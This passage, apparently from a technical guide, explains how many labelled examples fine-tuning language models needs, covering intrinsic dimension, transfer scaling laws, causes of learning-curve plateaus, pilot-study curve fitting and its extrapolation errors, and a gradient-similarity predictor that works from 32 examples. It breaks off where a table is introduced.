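Adjusting 207 numbers was enough to fine-tune RoBERTa-large on MRPC to the 90% target. When Aghajanyan and colleagues pretrained a RoBERTa-base and measured d90 every 10,000 steps, d90 fell steadily on six tasks, although pretraining used no data from them. Larger models also tended to have a lower d90, but the models in that comparison differed in pretraining method as well as size.

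Reaching 90% of the accuracy of full fine-tuning is less demanding than it sounds. On MRPC, always giving the more common answer scores about 68%. If full fine-tuning scored 88%, the target would be about 79%, only a little over halfway from 68% to 88%.

### What the bound says about data

For a model trained in this way on m examples, Aghajanyan and colleagues derive a bound that holds with high probability:

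test error ≤ training error + O(√(d/m))

The O stands for an unspecified constant factor. The projection and the pretrained weights are fixed before training, so everything the model learns from the labels is contained in d numbers. At limited precision, these numbers have only a limited number of possible combinations, so it is unlikely that one of the resulting models fits many examples by luck. The bound does not depend on the total number of weights, D, which helps explain how a model with hundreds of millions of weights can learn from a few thousand examples without just memorising them. Halving d halves the number of examples needed for the same guarantee.

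The bound is too loose to help decide how many examples to label, though. Its proof has an extra factor of log r inside the square root, where r is the number of values that each of the d numbers can take. For 32-bit numbers, log r is about 22. With the remaining constant set to 1, the bound for RoBERTa-large on the whole MRPC dataset is √(207 × 22 / 3,700), or about 1.1. An error rate can't exceed 1, so the bound guarantees nothing.

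Measuring d also requires training on the labelled data first, and the bound covers only models trained with d adjustable numbers. Aghajanyan and colleagues note that nobody had shown that ordinary fine-tuning stays within such a small space. The 1/√m term limits only the gap between training and test error, so it does not show that real curves have an exponent of 0.5.

Prasad, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality*, tested the link between dimension and performance on new problems. They wrote out the answers to GSM8K training problems in 14 styles, including bare answers, short explanations and runnable code, and fine-tuned the versions of Google's Gemma 3 with 1 billion and 4 billion weights on each style. They measured dimension as the smallest number of LoRA weights that reached a set training accuracy. Styles with a lower dimension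 gave better accuracy on new problems, with a rank correlation of 0.93 for the larger model and 0.75 for the smaller. When they replaced half of the short explanations with wrong ones, the dimension rose from 3.9 million to 2.7 billion and accuracy fell from 33% to 21%.

This supports the link, but every style used the same training problems, so the experiment did not test whether fewer examples are enough when the dimension is lower. A simpler measure, how predictable the written solutions were to the model before fine-tuning, did nearly as well on the larger model, with a correlation of 0.82.

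### Pretraining as extra data

In *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021) express the benefit of pretraining as an amount of data. They trained transformers of many sizes on varying amounts of Python code, some from scratch and some after pretraining on ordinary text. A model trained from scratch usually needs more Python to reach the same loss as a pretrained model of the same size fine-tuned on D_F characters. The extra amount is the effective data transferred, D_T. To measure it, the experimenter uses the from-scratch model's learning curve to find how much Python that model needs to match the fine-tuned model's loss, then subtracts D_F.

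When Python data was scarce, one formula fitted well:

D_T = k × D_F^α × N^β

N is the number of weights, excluding those that encode words and positions. After pretraining on text, k was 19,000, α was 0.18 and β was 0.38. Making the model ten times as large therefore multiplied the effective data by 2.4, while using ten times as much Python multiplied it by only 1.5. When half of the pretraining data was code in other languages, k was 11 times as high, α fell to 0.096 and β stayed the same.

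The benefit of pretraining (D_T) shrinks relative to the real data (D_F) as the real data grows. For a model with 40 million weights and 300,000 characters of Python, D_T is roughly 1,000 times D_F in the plotted curves. The formula gives about 470 times, so it is only a rough guide. With 3 million characters, it gives about 72 times.

In the formula, the amount of extra data that pretraining is worth (D_T) grows with the amount of fine-tuning data (D_F), and it grows fastest at the beginning. If D_T were fixed, the first few real examples would add almost nothing to it, and the curve would start at a low error and stay flat for a while. Hernandez and colleagues estimate that the first 300 characters of Python multiply the effective data by 2.8. By the same formula, another 2.8-fold increase requires a total of 90,000 characters. They call this estimate speculative because it extends the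 formula to amounts of data about 100,000 times smaller than any they measured. They also measured loss on unlabelled code, so the numbers do not carry over to accuracy on a labelled task.

How much data fine-tuning needs depends partly on the training recipe. In *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, Kotha and Liang (2026) mixed general web text back in while fine-tuning models with 150 million weights. This lowered the loss on the target data as much as ordinary fine-tuning would have with 1.87 times as much data for instruction following, 1.49 times as much for mathematics and 1.09 times as much for code. They suggest that ordinary fine-tuning uses data inefficiently because training is unstable in its first few steps and because it overfits to a few noisy examples.

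### When pretraining hurts

Pretraining can also hurt when task data is plentiful. Hernandez and colleagues found that their smallest models, with about a million weights, did better when trained from scratch if they had more than 100 million characters of Python. Small pretrained models did not catch up even with 10 or 100 times as much data as a model of their size could use. They call this ossification, because the pretrained weights no longer adapt well to new data. However, they did little tuning of the training settings, and they say that better settings might remove the effect and that larger models might behave differently. Someone labelling a few thousand examples for a model with billions of weights is very unlikely to run into it.

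Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, found a related problem in a larger model. After instruction tuning, a version of OLMo-1B pretrained on 3 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) scored up to 3% lower than one pretrained on 2.3 trillion, although it had been better before fine-tuning. In experiments with much smaller models, random weight changes of the same size hurt performance more the longer a model had been pretrained. An OLMo model with 7 billion weights showed no such decline when pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens, so the result is not a general reason to prefer a less-trained model.

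### Why the curve flattens

Random labelling errors in the training set can do little harm. Tänzer, Ruder and Rei (2021), in *Memorisation versus Generalisation in Pre-trained Language Models*, fine-tuned BERT to find names of people, places and organisations in text after randomly changing some of the training labels. With 30% noise, validation performance fell by only 0.9% if training stopped before the model began to memorise the wrong labels. They could also find the changed labels from the training loss alone, with an F1 score above 90%.

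*NoiseBench* (2024) reports that models memorised real labelling errors immediately but simulated ones only later. This is probably because real errors are less random and follow patterns that a model can learn. If annotators always label sarcastic praise as positive, for example, a model trained on more of their labels will still learn that mistake.

Wrong labels in the test set limit measured accuracy. If 4% of the labels in a two-class test set are wrong at random, a perfect model scores 96%, and a model that predicts the true class 95% of the time scores about 91.4%.

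Rare cases can make a curve look flat when it is still rising slowly. Tänzer and colleagues removed most of the sentences containing one type of name from the training data. On one dataset, BERT needed about 25 sentences with that type before it predicted the type at all, and its performance on the type levelled off at around 100. On a biomedical dataset, it needed almost 50 before it predicted the type. If a class makes up 1% of the texts, a random sample has to contain about 2,500 examples to include 25 of that class, and learning the class then adds at most one percentage point to overall accuracy. The threshold may be lower in a small, balanced training set, because the other types in this experiment were far more common than the rare one.

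The model itself can limit accuracy. In experiments by Vergara-Browne and colleagues, the pretrained Olmo 3 reached at most 67.6% on GSM8K with 7 billion weights and 78.4% with 32 billion. Further training can also raise the limit. The best accuracy from SmolLM3, which has 3 billion weights, rose from 58.4% to 82.8% after its developers trained it further, though that training included GSM8K's own training problems, which may explain part of the rise. Llama may have stayed far below human accuracy on MMLU because it lacked knowledge of the 57 subjects that a few thousand questions couldn't supply, but Je and Raffel did not test this.

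Finally, a test can be too easy to show further progress. A model with 99% accuracy can gain at most one more point, even if more training data would still improve its accuracy on harder texts.

### Telling the causes apart

It makes sense to first rule out a training problem by running the largest size for more steps. Each of the other causes could be tested with a further experiment.

| Possible cause | Experiment | Result that points to this cause |
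|---|---|---|
| Wrong test labels | Have someone relabel a random sample of the test set without seeing the old labels | Many labels change, and the model scores higher on the corrected sample |
| Wrong training labels | Correct the training labels and retrain on the same texts | Accuracy rises with no new texts |
| Rare cases | Sort the test errors by type and add training examples of the worst types | Those errors become less frequent |
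| Limits of the model | Fine-tune a larger or better pretrained model on the same examples | It levels off at a higher accuracy |
| Test too easy | Plot the loss, or use a harder test set | The loss still falls, or accuracy on the harder set still rises |

The relabelled sample has to be random. Checking only the examples that the model got wrong can raise its score but never lower it, because it misses the cases where the model agreed with a wrong label. Relabelling 200 examples is enough to detect a serious problem. If 5% of the labels are wrong, the estimated share of wrong labels has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points.

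If two annotators still disagree after discussing an example, the text or the labelling instructions are probably unclear, and more data of the same kind won't help. If a larger model levels off at the same accuracy and makes the same mistakes, that also suggests a problem with the labels or the texts. A plateau can have several causes at once, so fixing one may raise it only slightly.

### Why some curves rise late

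Nobody appears to have tested why some of Je and Raffel's tasks improved only late, but other experiments suggest several reasons.

The thresholds that Tänzer and colleagues found would produce this shape when many classes are rare. Accuracy on a class stays at zero until the model has enough examples of it, and several classes may pass the threshold at about the same training-set size.

Accuracy may also rise late because a model relies on a superficial rule until its training data includes enough examples that contradict it, as the experiment by Warstadt and colleagues suggests. If 1% of texts contradict the rule, a random sample of 50 has a 61% chance of containing none of them, and a sample of 500 has less than a 1% chance. The experiment showed models switching rules, but the idea that this explains late rises on real tasks is conjecture.

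A model can also start out predicting one label for nearly every example in a dataset, and its accuracy stays near the level of guessing until this bias weakens. *Pathologies of Pre-trained Language Models in Few-shot Fine-tuning* (2022) reports that BERT and RoBERTa tended to have this bias before fine-tuning, and that fine-tuning on more examples reduced it.

Accuracy can also hide gradual progress. Suppose an answer is right only if the model gets all five steps right. If it gets each step right 50% of the time, it gets the answer right 3% of the time. At 80% per step, that rises to 33%, and at 95% to 77%. Tasks such as tracking objects through several swaps may work this way, and plotting the loss or scoring each step separately would show whether they do.

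Je and Raffel hypothesize instead that tasks with irregular or varied examples need more data because the examples pull the weights in different directions. On their 30 tasks, the amount of disagreement between examples helped predict how much data a task needed, but they leave the theoretical explanation to future work.

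## Fitting a curve and estimating how many examples a target needs

Someone with 400 labels and an accuracy of 86% may want to know how many labels they would need to reach 89%. They can run a pilot study, measuring accuracy at several training sizes up to 400, then fit a formula to the results and extend it to larger sizes. The estimate can be wrong by a factor of ten or more, because small errors in the pilot grow with the distance of the extrapolation and the formula may not hold beyond the measured sizes.

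### Defining the target

The amount of data needed to reach "full performance" depends heavily on how that term is defined. The table uses the invented curve introduced earlier, error(n) = 0.08 + 1.2 × n^(−0.5), and treats 10,000 examples as the full data, which gives an accuracy of 90.8%.

| Definition of "enough" | Accuracy needed | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| 95% of full-data accuracy | 86.3% | 440 |
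| Doubling the data would add less than 1 point | 88.6% | 1,240 |
| 95% of the gain over a 50% guesser | 88.8% | 1,370 |
| Within 1 point of full-data accuracy | 89.8% | 2,980 |
| 99% of full-data accuracy | 89.9% | 3,240 |
| Within 1 point of the 92% limit | 91.0% | 14,400 |

A target set as a share of full-data accuracy is lenient, because guessing reaches 55% of full-data accuracy on this task. The target also depends on the size of the full dataset. If that dataset had 20,000 examples, reaching 99% of full-data accuracy would take about 4,650 examples instead of 3,240, even with the same task and model.

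Mohr and van Rijn name two of these definitions. The saturation point (last row of the table) is the size beyond which performance stays within a small distance of its limit. The pre-exponential point (second row) is the size from which multiplying the data by some factor gains less than a chosen amount. The pre-exponential point is more useful for planning because it doesn't require knowing the limit.

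In real curves too, the number of examples needed depends on whether the target is a share of the full-data score or of the gain from fine-tuning. *On the effectiveness of limited-data large language model fine-tuning for Arabic* reports scores for GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, on judging the sentiment of Arabic texts. The model scored 0.703 without fine-tuning, 0.736 with 50 examples, 0.778 with 500, 0.803 with 8,425 and 0.812 with all 16,851. It passed 95% of the full-data score (0.771) by 500 examples, but needed more than 8,425 to reach 0.807, which is 95% of the way from 0.703 to 0.812.

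An absolute target avoids the problem. *Human level information extraction from clinical reports with finetuned language models* used the accuracy of a second human annotator as its target. On four sets of clinical reports, a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B matched that accuracy with 100, 95, 43 and 72 training reports. The model was tested only with 0%, 25%, 50% and 100% of the training data, so fewer reports may be enough.

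### Running the pilot

1. Choose four to six sizes that grow by a constant ratio, such as 50, 100, 200 and 400. Three is the minimum for a formula with three unknowns, and it leaves nothing over to check the fit.
2. Train several runs at each size, with a new subset for each run as far as the labels allow, and average the scores.
3. Weight each average by 1/σ², where σ is the spread of single runs at that size, so that the noisy small sizes count for less.
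4. Fit the floor, b and c of the inverse power law by weighted least squares.
5. Solve for the number of examples: n = (b / (target error − floor))^(1/c). With a floor of 0.08, b = 1.2, c = 0.5 and a target error of 0.11, this is (1.2/0.03)² = 1,600.
6. Report an interval for n, not just the single answer.
7. Refit without the largest size and see how well the curve predicts it.

Step 4 needs no special software, because once c is fixed the formula is a straight line in x = n^(−c), with the floor as its intercept and b as its slope. Hoiem, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Curves for Analysis of Deep Networks*, try values of c from 0.01 to 0.99, fit the line for each, and keep the c with the best fit after a small penalty for distance from 0.5.

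Their weights come from a simple model of the spread, σ² = A + B/n, where A is the variance from the seed and B/n is the variance from the choice of examples. They fit B to all the runs on a curve at once, because a separate estimate from a few runs at each size is unreliable. On 16 image classifiers, they left out one size at a time and predicted the result at that size from the others. The typical error was 1.04 points with these weights and 1.21 without weights.

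At the pilot's largest size, every run uses the same examples, so the measured spread leaves out the variance from the choice of examples. B/n, from the model of the spread, gives a rough value for that variance.

*Scaling Laws for Classical Machine Learning on Tabular Data* (2026) fits the same formula to seven sizes, keeping the floor between 0 and 1 and the exponent between 0 and 3. Limits like these stop the software from returning a negative error rate. All 1,648 fits to individual repeats converged, but this only means that the software found a best curve, which it will also do for bad data.

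For three sizes in a constant ratio r, there is an exact solution that anyone can work out by hand. Let d₁ be the fall in error from the smallest size to the middle one and d₂ the fall from the middle one to the largest:

c = log(d₁/d₂) / log(r)

floor = error at the largest size − d₂² / (d₁ − d₂)

If the error is 0.20, 0.14 and 0.11 at 100, 400 and 1,600 examples, the successive drops are d₁ = 0.06 and d₂ = 0.03. The exponent is then c = log(0.06/0.03) / log 4 = 0.5, and the error floor is 0.11 − 0.03²/(0.06 − 0.03) = 0.08.

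### How noise changes the answer

Suppose a pilot measured an error of 0.20 at 100 examples and 0.14 at 400, and the experimenter fixes c at 0.5. The estimated floor is then 0.08, and reaching a target error of 0.11 takes 1,600 examples. The table shows how these estimates change if the second measurement is off by one or two points.

| Error measured at 400 | Fitted floor | Examples for an error of 0.11 |
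|---|---|---|
| 0.13 | 0.06 | 780 |
| 0.14 | 0.08 | 1,600 |
| 0.15 | 0.10 | 10,000 |
| 0.16 | 0.12 | Never |

With these two sizes and c = 0.5, the fitted floor is twice the second error minus the first, so a one-point mistake at 400 examples moves the floor by two points. The estimated number of examples needed depends on the gap between the floor and the target, which is only three points. If both measurements have a standard error of one point, the floor has a standard error of 2.2 points. In about 9% of such pilots, the fitted floor would be above the target, wrongly implying that no amount of data is enough.

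Using more sizes and more runs improves the estimate but takes more resources. The next table assumes sizes of 50, 100, 200 and 400, equal precision at each size, and a known exponent of 0.5. The interval contains every n at which the 95% band around the fitted curve includes an error of 0.11. The run counts assume a run-to-run spread of 2 points and new examples for every run.

| Standard error at each size | Runs per size | 95% interval for n (true value 1,600) |
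|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 4 | 640 to over 100,000 |
| 0.5 points | 16 | 920 to 4,400 |
| 0.25 points | 64 | 1,170 to 2,400 |

Even four runs per size, which is more than many people would do, gives an interval that is useless for budgeting. The intervals are lopsided because the curve is nearly flat near the target, so a slightly higher curve greatly increases the estimated number of examples needed.

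These intervals are also too narrow, because c isn't known in advance. With the same two measurements, 0.20 and 0.14, the estimate is 1,080 examples if c is 0.3, 1,600 if c is 0.5 and 4,600 if c is 0.7. At c = 0.8, the fitted curve never reaches the target, because a larger exponent makes the curve flatten sooner and raises the fitted floor. Estimating c from the data is no better when there are few sizes. With three measurements at 100, 400 and 1,600 examples, changing the middle one from 0.14 to 0.13 moves the fitted c from 0.5 to 0.9, and changing it to 0.15 moves c to 0.16 and makes the floor negative. In a small pilot, it's reasonable to fit the curve with c fixed at 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 in turn and report all three estimates.

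Experimenters usually use the bootstrap to get an interval for n that includes the uncertainty in c. They draw runs at random, with replacement, from those at each size, refit the whole curve, solve for n, and repeat this about a thousand times. The interval is the middle 95% of the answers, where "never" counts as an answer if a refitted curve doesn't reach the target. With nested subsets, they should resample whole shuffles instead of individual runs.

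Zheng and colleagues applied the bootstrap to language models fine-tuned with QLoRA, a version of LoRA that stores the original weights in compressed form. They plotted task error against the computing used rather than against n. The fitted exponent was 0.45 (interval 0.2 to 0.7) for a Llama model with 1 billion weights and 0.24 (interval −0.3 to 1.3) for an OPT model with 2.7 billion weights. The second interval includes both error that rises with more training and error that falls faster than in almost any published curve. They attribute this uncertainty to the small number of measured points.

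Hoiem and colleagues tested what survives this kind of noise. They took one measurement at each of four sizes, fitted the curve, and repeated this 100 times with fresh random measurements. The fitted floor varied widely, but the error at the largest size and the local slope of the curve were fairly stable. They therefore summarise a curve by its error at N examples, e_N, and by β_N, the amount the error would rise with a quarter of the data. The error with d times as much data is then roughly

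e(d × N) ≈ e_N + (1/√d − 1) × β_N

In the running example, e_N is 0.14 and β_N is 0.06 at N = 400, so four times the data should reduce the error by half of β_N, or 0.03, to 0.11.

### Choosing a formula

Many other formulas have two or three unknowns and produce a curve that flattens. The table compares some of them, each passing exactly through the same two measurements, an error of 0.20 at 100 examples and 0.14 at 400.

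| Formula for the error | What it assumes | Examples for an error of 0.11 |
|---|---|---|
| floor + b × n^(−0.5) | Floor fitted, here 8% | 1,600 |
| b × n^(−c) | No floor | 1,020 |
| a − b × log(n) | Equal gain from every doubling | 800 |
| 1 − (2/π) × arctan(p × n + q) | Accuracy approaches 100% | 670 |
| floor + (0.5 − floor) × D₀/(n + D₀) | Starts from guessing, floor fitted, here 11.4% | Never |

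These formulas all fit the pilot data perfectly, so the pilot can't be used to choose between them. Their predictions differ only where there are no measurements. The logarithmic formula must fail for large training sets, because it predicts zero error at about 10,000 examples and negative error beyond that, but it can still be accurate for short extrapolations.

The last formula comes from *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026), which covers small classifiers trained on the activations of frozen Qwen2.5 models. D₀ is the number of labels at which the error has fallen halfway from chance level to its floor. Among formulas with one unknown constant for the effect of labels, this one fitted 70 measurements best, with a typical error of 0.017 against 0.028 for the next best. Unlike the inverse power law, it gives sensible values at very small n. These classifiers have far fewer trainable parameters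 than a fine-tuned transformer, so their curves may flatten differently.

Adding unknowns to a formula improves its fit to the measured points but may not improve its predictions beyond them. For extrapolation, Mohr and van Rijn recommend the formula that predicts best beyond the measured points over the one that fits those points best. In an experiment by Hoiem and colleagues, a formula with four unknowns fitted the measured errors slightly better than the inverse power law with three, but its typical error on a left-out size was 1.30 points, compared with 1.04 for the power law. Fixing the power law's exponent c at 0.5 raised that error to 1.42, so fitting the exponent was worthwhile with five well-measured sizes.

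An experimenter can also combine several formulas. *Revisiting Sample Size Determination in Natural Language Understanding* (Chang, Rashid and colleagues, 2023) combined a power law without a floor, an inverse power law with a floor, and a formula with four unknowns. On most of its tasks, the combination predicted better than any of the three alone. Combining formulas reduces the error from choosing a bad one, but if all of them flatten too early, so does the combination. Wide disagreement between the formulas is also useful to report. The table above, for example, would justify reporting that the target might be reached with as few as 700 examples or might never be reached.

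### Tests on real curves

Chang and colleagues ran the best-known test for text classification, though their models are now dated. They trained a six-layer transformer, apparently from scratch, on two sentiment tasks, one news-sorting task and one task of sorting encyclopaedia entries. They fitted the formulas to results from training on 1% to 10% of the data, then predicted accuracy for training on 55% to 100%. The combined formula was off by about 0.9 points on average.

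However, 10% of the data was between about 1,700 and 39,000 labels, which is more than most projects collect. Many curves are also nearly flat by then, so predicting no further change might have done well too. An error of 0.9 points in accuracy can still be a large error in n, as the noise example shows. The result on weighting is more useful for small projects. Giving more weight to the larger sizes cut the inverse power law's error on film reviews from 0.8 points to 0.4.

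In *Sample Size Considerations for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Named Entity Recognition*, Majdik, Graham and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned four models to find the names of people and organisations in conflict-of-interest statements from medical journals. They drew 2,500 random training sets from 343 annotated statements and fitted two straight lines, joined at a break point, to the results. The break came at 439 sentences for RoBERTa-large and 527 for GPT-2 large, and they concluded that training on more sentences than that brought no meaningful improvement.

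Fitting two joined lines will produce a break in any smooth curve that flattens, even one without a threshold, so a break point of this kind isn't a property of the task. If the curve follows the inverse power law, the break moves in proportion to the range of sizes, so training sets ten times as large would have put it at ten times as many sentences. The study used training sets of 5 to 1,031 sentences and did not test any prediction beyond that range. Majdik and colleagues warn that their numbers may not apply to very different tasks. They also surveyed 93 earlier papers that used human-labelled data for this kind of task and found that only three justified the amount of data they used, all by citing earlier papers.

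Extrapolating from a realistic pilot is harder. In *Predicting Fine-tuned Performance on Larger Datasets Before Creating Them*, Kuramoto and Suzuki (2025) fine-tuned BERT on 100 to 1,000 reviews and predicted the results for up to 100,000. The score rose linearly with the logarithm of the number of examples processed (dataset size times epochs) until it levelled off, and the slope was about the same at every dataset size. They used one line to estimate the slope and a second to predict where the rise stops for a larger dataset. Each result is an average over five seeds.

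| Task | Examples | Actual score | Predicted | Predicted without the 100-example runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel reviews, 9 topics (accuracy) | 5,000 | 81.4 | 84.2 | 80.6 |
| Film reviews, 2 classes (accuracy) | 30,000 | 93.6 | 95.4 | 93.3 |
| Appliance reviews, 5 ratings (F1) | 100,000 | 52.3 | 43.3 | 43.6 |
| Medicine reviews, 10 ratings (accuracy) | 100,000 | 53.8 | 43.6 | 45.2 |

The predictions were good for hotels and films but about nine or ten points too low for the other two. On medicine reviews, accuracy rose by 11.5 points between 2,000 and 100,000 examples, while the prediction rose by about 3. Combining the two lines as written makes the predicted score grow with the logarithm of the logarithm of n, which is extremely slow and may explain the shortfall.

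Leaving out the 100-example runs improved most predictions. Kuramoto and Suzuki justify the exclusion by noting that fine-tuning had not improved performance at that size on some tasks. An experimenter should decide what to exclude before seeing results from larger training sets, for instance with a rule that drops any size where the model does no better than guessing.

Rough predictions can be good enough for a yes-or-no decision. For the appliance reviews, the method predicted that even 100,000 examples would not bring the F1 score to 80. That was correct, although the predicted score was nine points off the actual score of 52.

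Intervals also need testing. *A Probabilistic Method to Predict Classifier Accuracy on Larger Datasets* (Harvey, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses scores measured at five sizes, from 60 to 360 medical images, to predict the score with up to 20,000. Its method, a Gaussian process, treats the true curve as a random function that varies around a fitted formula, and varies more the further it is from the measured sizes. It also uses an expert's opinion about the highest achievable score.

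Up to twice the pilot size, the power law and the arctan curve performed similarly on most tasks. Beyond that, the power law did better. At 20,000 images, its 95% intervals contained the true score 100% of the time on six of seven tasks, so they were wider than necessary, and only 49% of the time on the seventh. Without the prior assumptions, the intervals on the three chest X-ray tasks contained the true score 55%, 14% and 0% of the time. With the arctan curve, coverage was below 50% on five of the seven tasks. So at 50 times the pilot size, a 95% interval taken straight from curve-fitting software can miss the true score far more than 5% of the time.

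### Evidence from larger models

Direct tests on large language models are scarce, but the Arabic results for GPT-4o mini allow a small one. An inverse power law with c = 0.5 through the scores at 50 and 500 examples has a ceiling of 0.797, but the model scored 0.803 with 8,425 examples and 0.812 with the full 16,851. A logarithmic curve through the same two points predicts 0.842 for the full data, which is three points too high. The logarithmic curve reaches 0.80 at about 1,700 examples, and the power law never reaches it. This is weak evidence because it comes from one learning curve and two pilot points, but the errors look much like those for BERT.

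Research on how performance grows with pretraining, rather than with the number of fine-tuning examples, also calls for caution. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalysed published attempts to predict task performance from pretraining loss and found a close fit to a linear trend in only 39% of cases. Small changes in the experimental setting could alter the trend completely. Instead of a fixed formula, *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trains a neural network to extend curves, using the results of many existing models. The network's average error over 66 tasks was 1.99 points, compared with 3.56 for a standard logistic formula.

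Learning from other curves makes sense for fine-tuning too, since four or five pilot points contain so little information. *Zero-Shot Performance Prediction for Probabilistic Scaling Laws* (2025) tests this for translation by predicting the last nine points of a 1.2-billion-weight model's curve from that model's first points and the complete curves of two smaller models. This saves computing but not labels, because the smaller models have already trained on the largest datasets. Saving labels would require curves from other tasks.

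### When extrapolation fails

Jain, Swaminathan and colleagues (2023), in *A Meta-Learning Approach to Predicting Performance and Data Requirements*, fitted the power law to image classifiers fine-tuned on one to five images per class for most of their 16 datasets. Error falls slowly at these sizes, and the fitted curve extends that slow decline to larger sizes, so it overestimates how many examples a target needs. When reaching the target took 90% of the dataset, the estimate was about 20 times too high on one dataset, 40 times on another and over 1,000 times on three more.

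Their remedy is a formula with two parts. On a plot of log error against log n, it is a curve up to a switching point and a straight line after it, and a model trained on other datasets' curves predicts where the switch comes. This cut the average error in predicted accuracy from 9.2 points to 5.8, but the estimates of n were still far off on several datasets. The biggest improvement came from collecting the data in up to five rounds, refitting after each one, and never going beyond the size at which the prediction was still reasonably certain. The amount collected was then between 0.8 and 2.3 times the amount needed, averaged over three repeats. Collecting too few labels in one round does no harm, since the next round can add more, but money spent on too many labels can't be recovered.

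A larger pilot also helped. The plain power law's average error was 3.2 points with 30% of each dataset and 1.4 points with 50%.

**Late rises.** Under an inverse power law, each doubling of the data gains less than the one before. In the 30-task average that Je and Raffel measured, however, going from 100 to 200 examples gained more than going from 50 to 100. No inverse power law fits a pilot with this pattern, and software that returns one anyway will mostly be fitting noise. Such a pilot has not yet reached the part of the curve that the formula describes, so the experimenter should measure a larger size before extrapolating.

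A fine-tuned model's score can fall as training data is added. *SynthEHR-eviction* fine-tuned models to recognise evictions in medical notes. The F1 score of Qwen2.5-7B rose from 0.748 with 200 examples to 0.853 with 3,000 and 0.912 with 5,000, then fell to 0.850 with 10,000, which the paper describes as a sign of overfitting. Someone who stopped measuring at 5,000 would have expected more data to raise the score further. The formulas in common use cannot turn downwards, and Yan and colleagues found that the squared error of a four-constant power law was typically more than ten times higher on curves that got worse at some point. If a decline comes from the training settings, as it may have in *SynthEHR-eviction*, retuning them at the larger size could remove it.

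A learning curve applies only to models trained the same way. In the study of clinical reports, average accuracy was 89.3% at a learning rate of 0.0001, 80.3% at a tenth of that rate and 5.0% at ten times that rate. The number of passes over the data also matters. *Scaling Laws For Data-Constrained Dense Retrieval* (2026), on training search systems, points out that formulas that assume a single pass cannot predict the lowest loss a model reaches over repeated passes.

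In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, the error floor was about 15% for a model with 1 billion weights and 6% for one with 72 billion. By the paper's fitted rule, the small model needed 3,400 labels to get halfway to its floor, and the large one needed about 400. A pilot on the small model would therefore have misjudged both the large model's error floor and the number of labels needed to approach it. Je and Raffel make a similar objection to published scaling formulas for fine-tuning, because their constants are unknown until someone has fine-tuned on the task.

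**Different texts or labelling rules.** Majdik and colleagues found that scores fell when the training sentences contained more than about 1.4 names each, close to the average in their data, and they advise matching the training texts to the texts the model will be used on. A pilot on texts picked because they looked informative will give the wrong curve for a random sample. Changing the labelling instructions halfway through has a similar effect, since the old and new labels describe slightly different tasks, and mixing them raises the error that remains however many examples are added. Because the pilot is small, relabelling it under the new rules and fitting the curve again is usually the least work.

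An interval doesn't account for any of these failures. Mohr and van Rijn distinguish uncertainty about the performance at a given size, about the constants in the formula, and about whether the formula is the right kind. They knew of no method that explicitly dealt with the third. Even without noise, a fit can give a zero-width interval around a wrong answer.

It is safest to extrapolate over short distances. In tests by Harvey and colleagues, the choice of formula made little difference within about twice the pilot size, but errors of several points were common at ten times or more. For small budgets, labelling another 400 examples, say, and measuring the result may be better than extrapolating. *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs* (2026), which studies how to divide a labelling budget between two kinds of training, leaves budgets below 5,000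 out of its main analysis because the curves there can be noisy, and adds that trying the options directly can be cheap at that scale.

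## Estimating the need from a few dozen labelled examples

Fitting a curve to a pilot study takes a few hundred labels and dozens of training runs, and the estimate is often too imprecise for budgeting. Je and Raffel estimate the shape of the curve from 32 labelled examples, without fine-tuning the model on the task. They compare how different examples would change the model's weights. If most examples would change the weights in similar ways, the model should need few of them to learn the task.

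### How the predictor works

The experimenter needs the pretrained model, a pool of unlabelled texts from the task (Je and Raffel used up to 2,500), and someone who can label 32 of them.

1. Run the model on every text in the pool and record its confidence, which is the average probability it gave to the words or word pieces of its own answer.
2. Keep the 10% of texts with the lowest confidence, pick 32 of them at random, and label those.
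3. Attach LoRA matrices to the model and compute the gradient of the loss on each labelled example. This gives one long list of numbers per example, and no weights change.
4. Compute the cosine similarity of the two gradients in each of the 496 possible pairs. It is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed.
5. Take the median of the 496 values.
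6. Convert it into a predicted area under the scaled learning curve. For Llama 3.1 8B, area = 0.310 + 0.545 × median.

The two constants in step 6 come from a linear regression on the 30 tasks whose learning curves Je and Raffel had already measured.

*Stiffness* (2019), a study of how neural networks generalise, gives a reason why step 4 might be informative. A small training step of size α on example i changes the loss on example j by about −α × (g_i · g_j), where g_i and g_j are the gradients of the loss on each example and the dot is their inner product. Learning from one example therefore lowers the loss on the other when the gradients point the same way, and raises it when they point in opposite directions.

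Restricting the comparison to low-confidence examples matters a great deal, though it is less clear why. Je and Raffel cite research suggesting that a model learns most from examples it predicts with low confidence.

Computing the prediction takes about 5% of the compute of one 500-step fine-tuning run, if a backward pass takes twice as long as a forward pass, as Je and Raffel assume. The LoRA gradients of 32 examples fit in about 10 GB of memory. Full gradients would take about 512 GB and did not predict the area any better.

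### From the area to a number of examples

An area alone does not show how many examples a target needs. Je and Raffel therefore assume that the scaled curve has the form

f(x) = x^p

where x runs from 0 to 1 along the data axis. The curve starts at the zero-shot score (f = 0) and reaches the ceiling (f = 1) at the right-hand end. The area under it is the integral of x^p from 0 to 1, which is 1/(p + 1). Setting this equal to the predicted area gives

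p = (1 − area) / area

Because the data axis is logarithmic, x = log(n) / log(5,000). To reach a scaled score y, the experimenter solves x^p = y for x and converts x back into a number of examples:

n = 5,000^(y^(area / (1 − area)))

Suppose that Llama's zero-shot accuracy on a task is 40%, human accuracy is 90%, and the target is 80%. The target covers 40 of the 50 points between zero-shot and human accuracy, so y = 40/50 = 0.8. If the median similarity is 0.2, the predicted area is 0.310 + 0.545 × 0.2 = 0.419. Then area / (1 − area) = 0.72, x = 0.8^0.72 = 0.85, and n = 5,000^0.85, or about 1,400 examples. Multiplying 5,000 by x instead would give about 4,260, roughly three times as many.

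The table repeats the calculation for other targets, and for areas 0.086 higher and lower, which is the predictor's average error.

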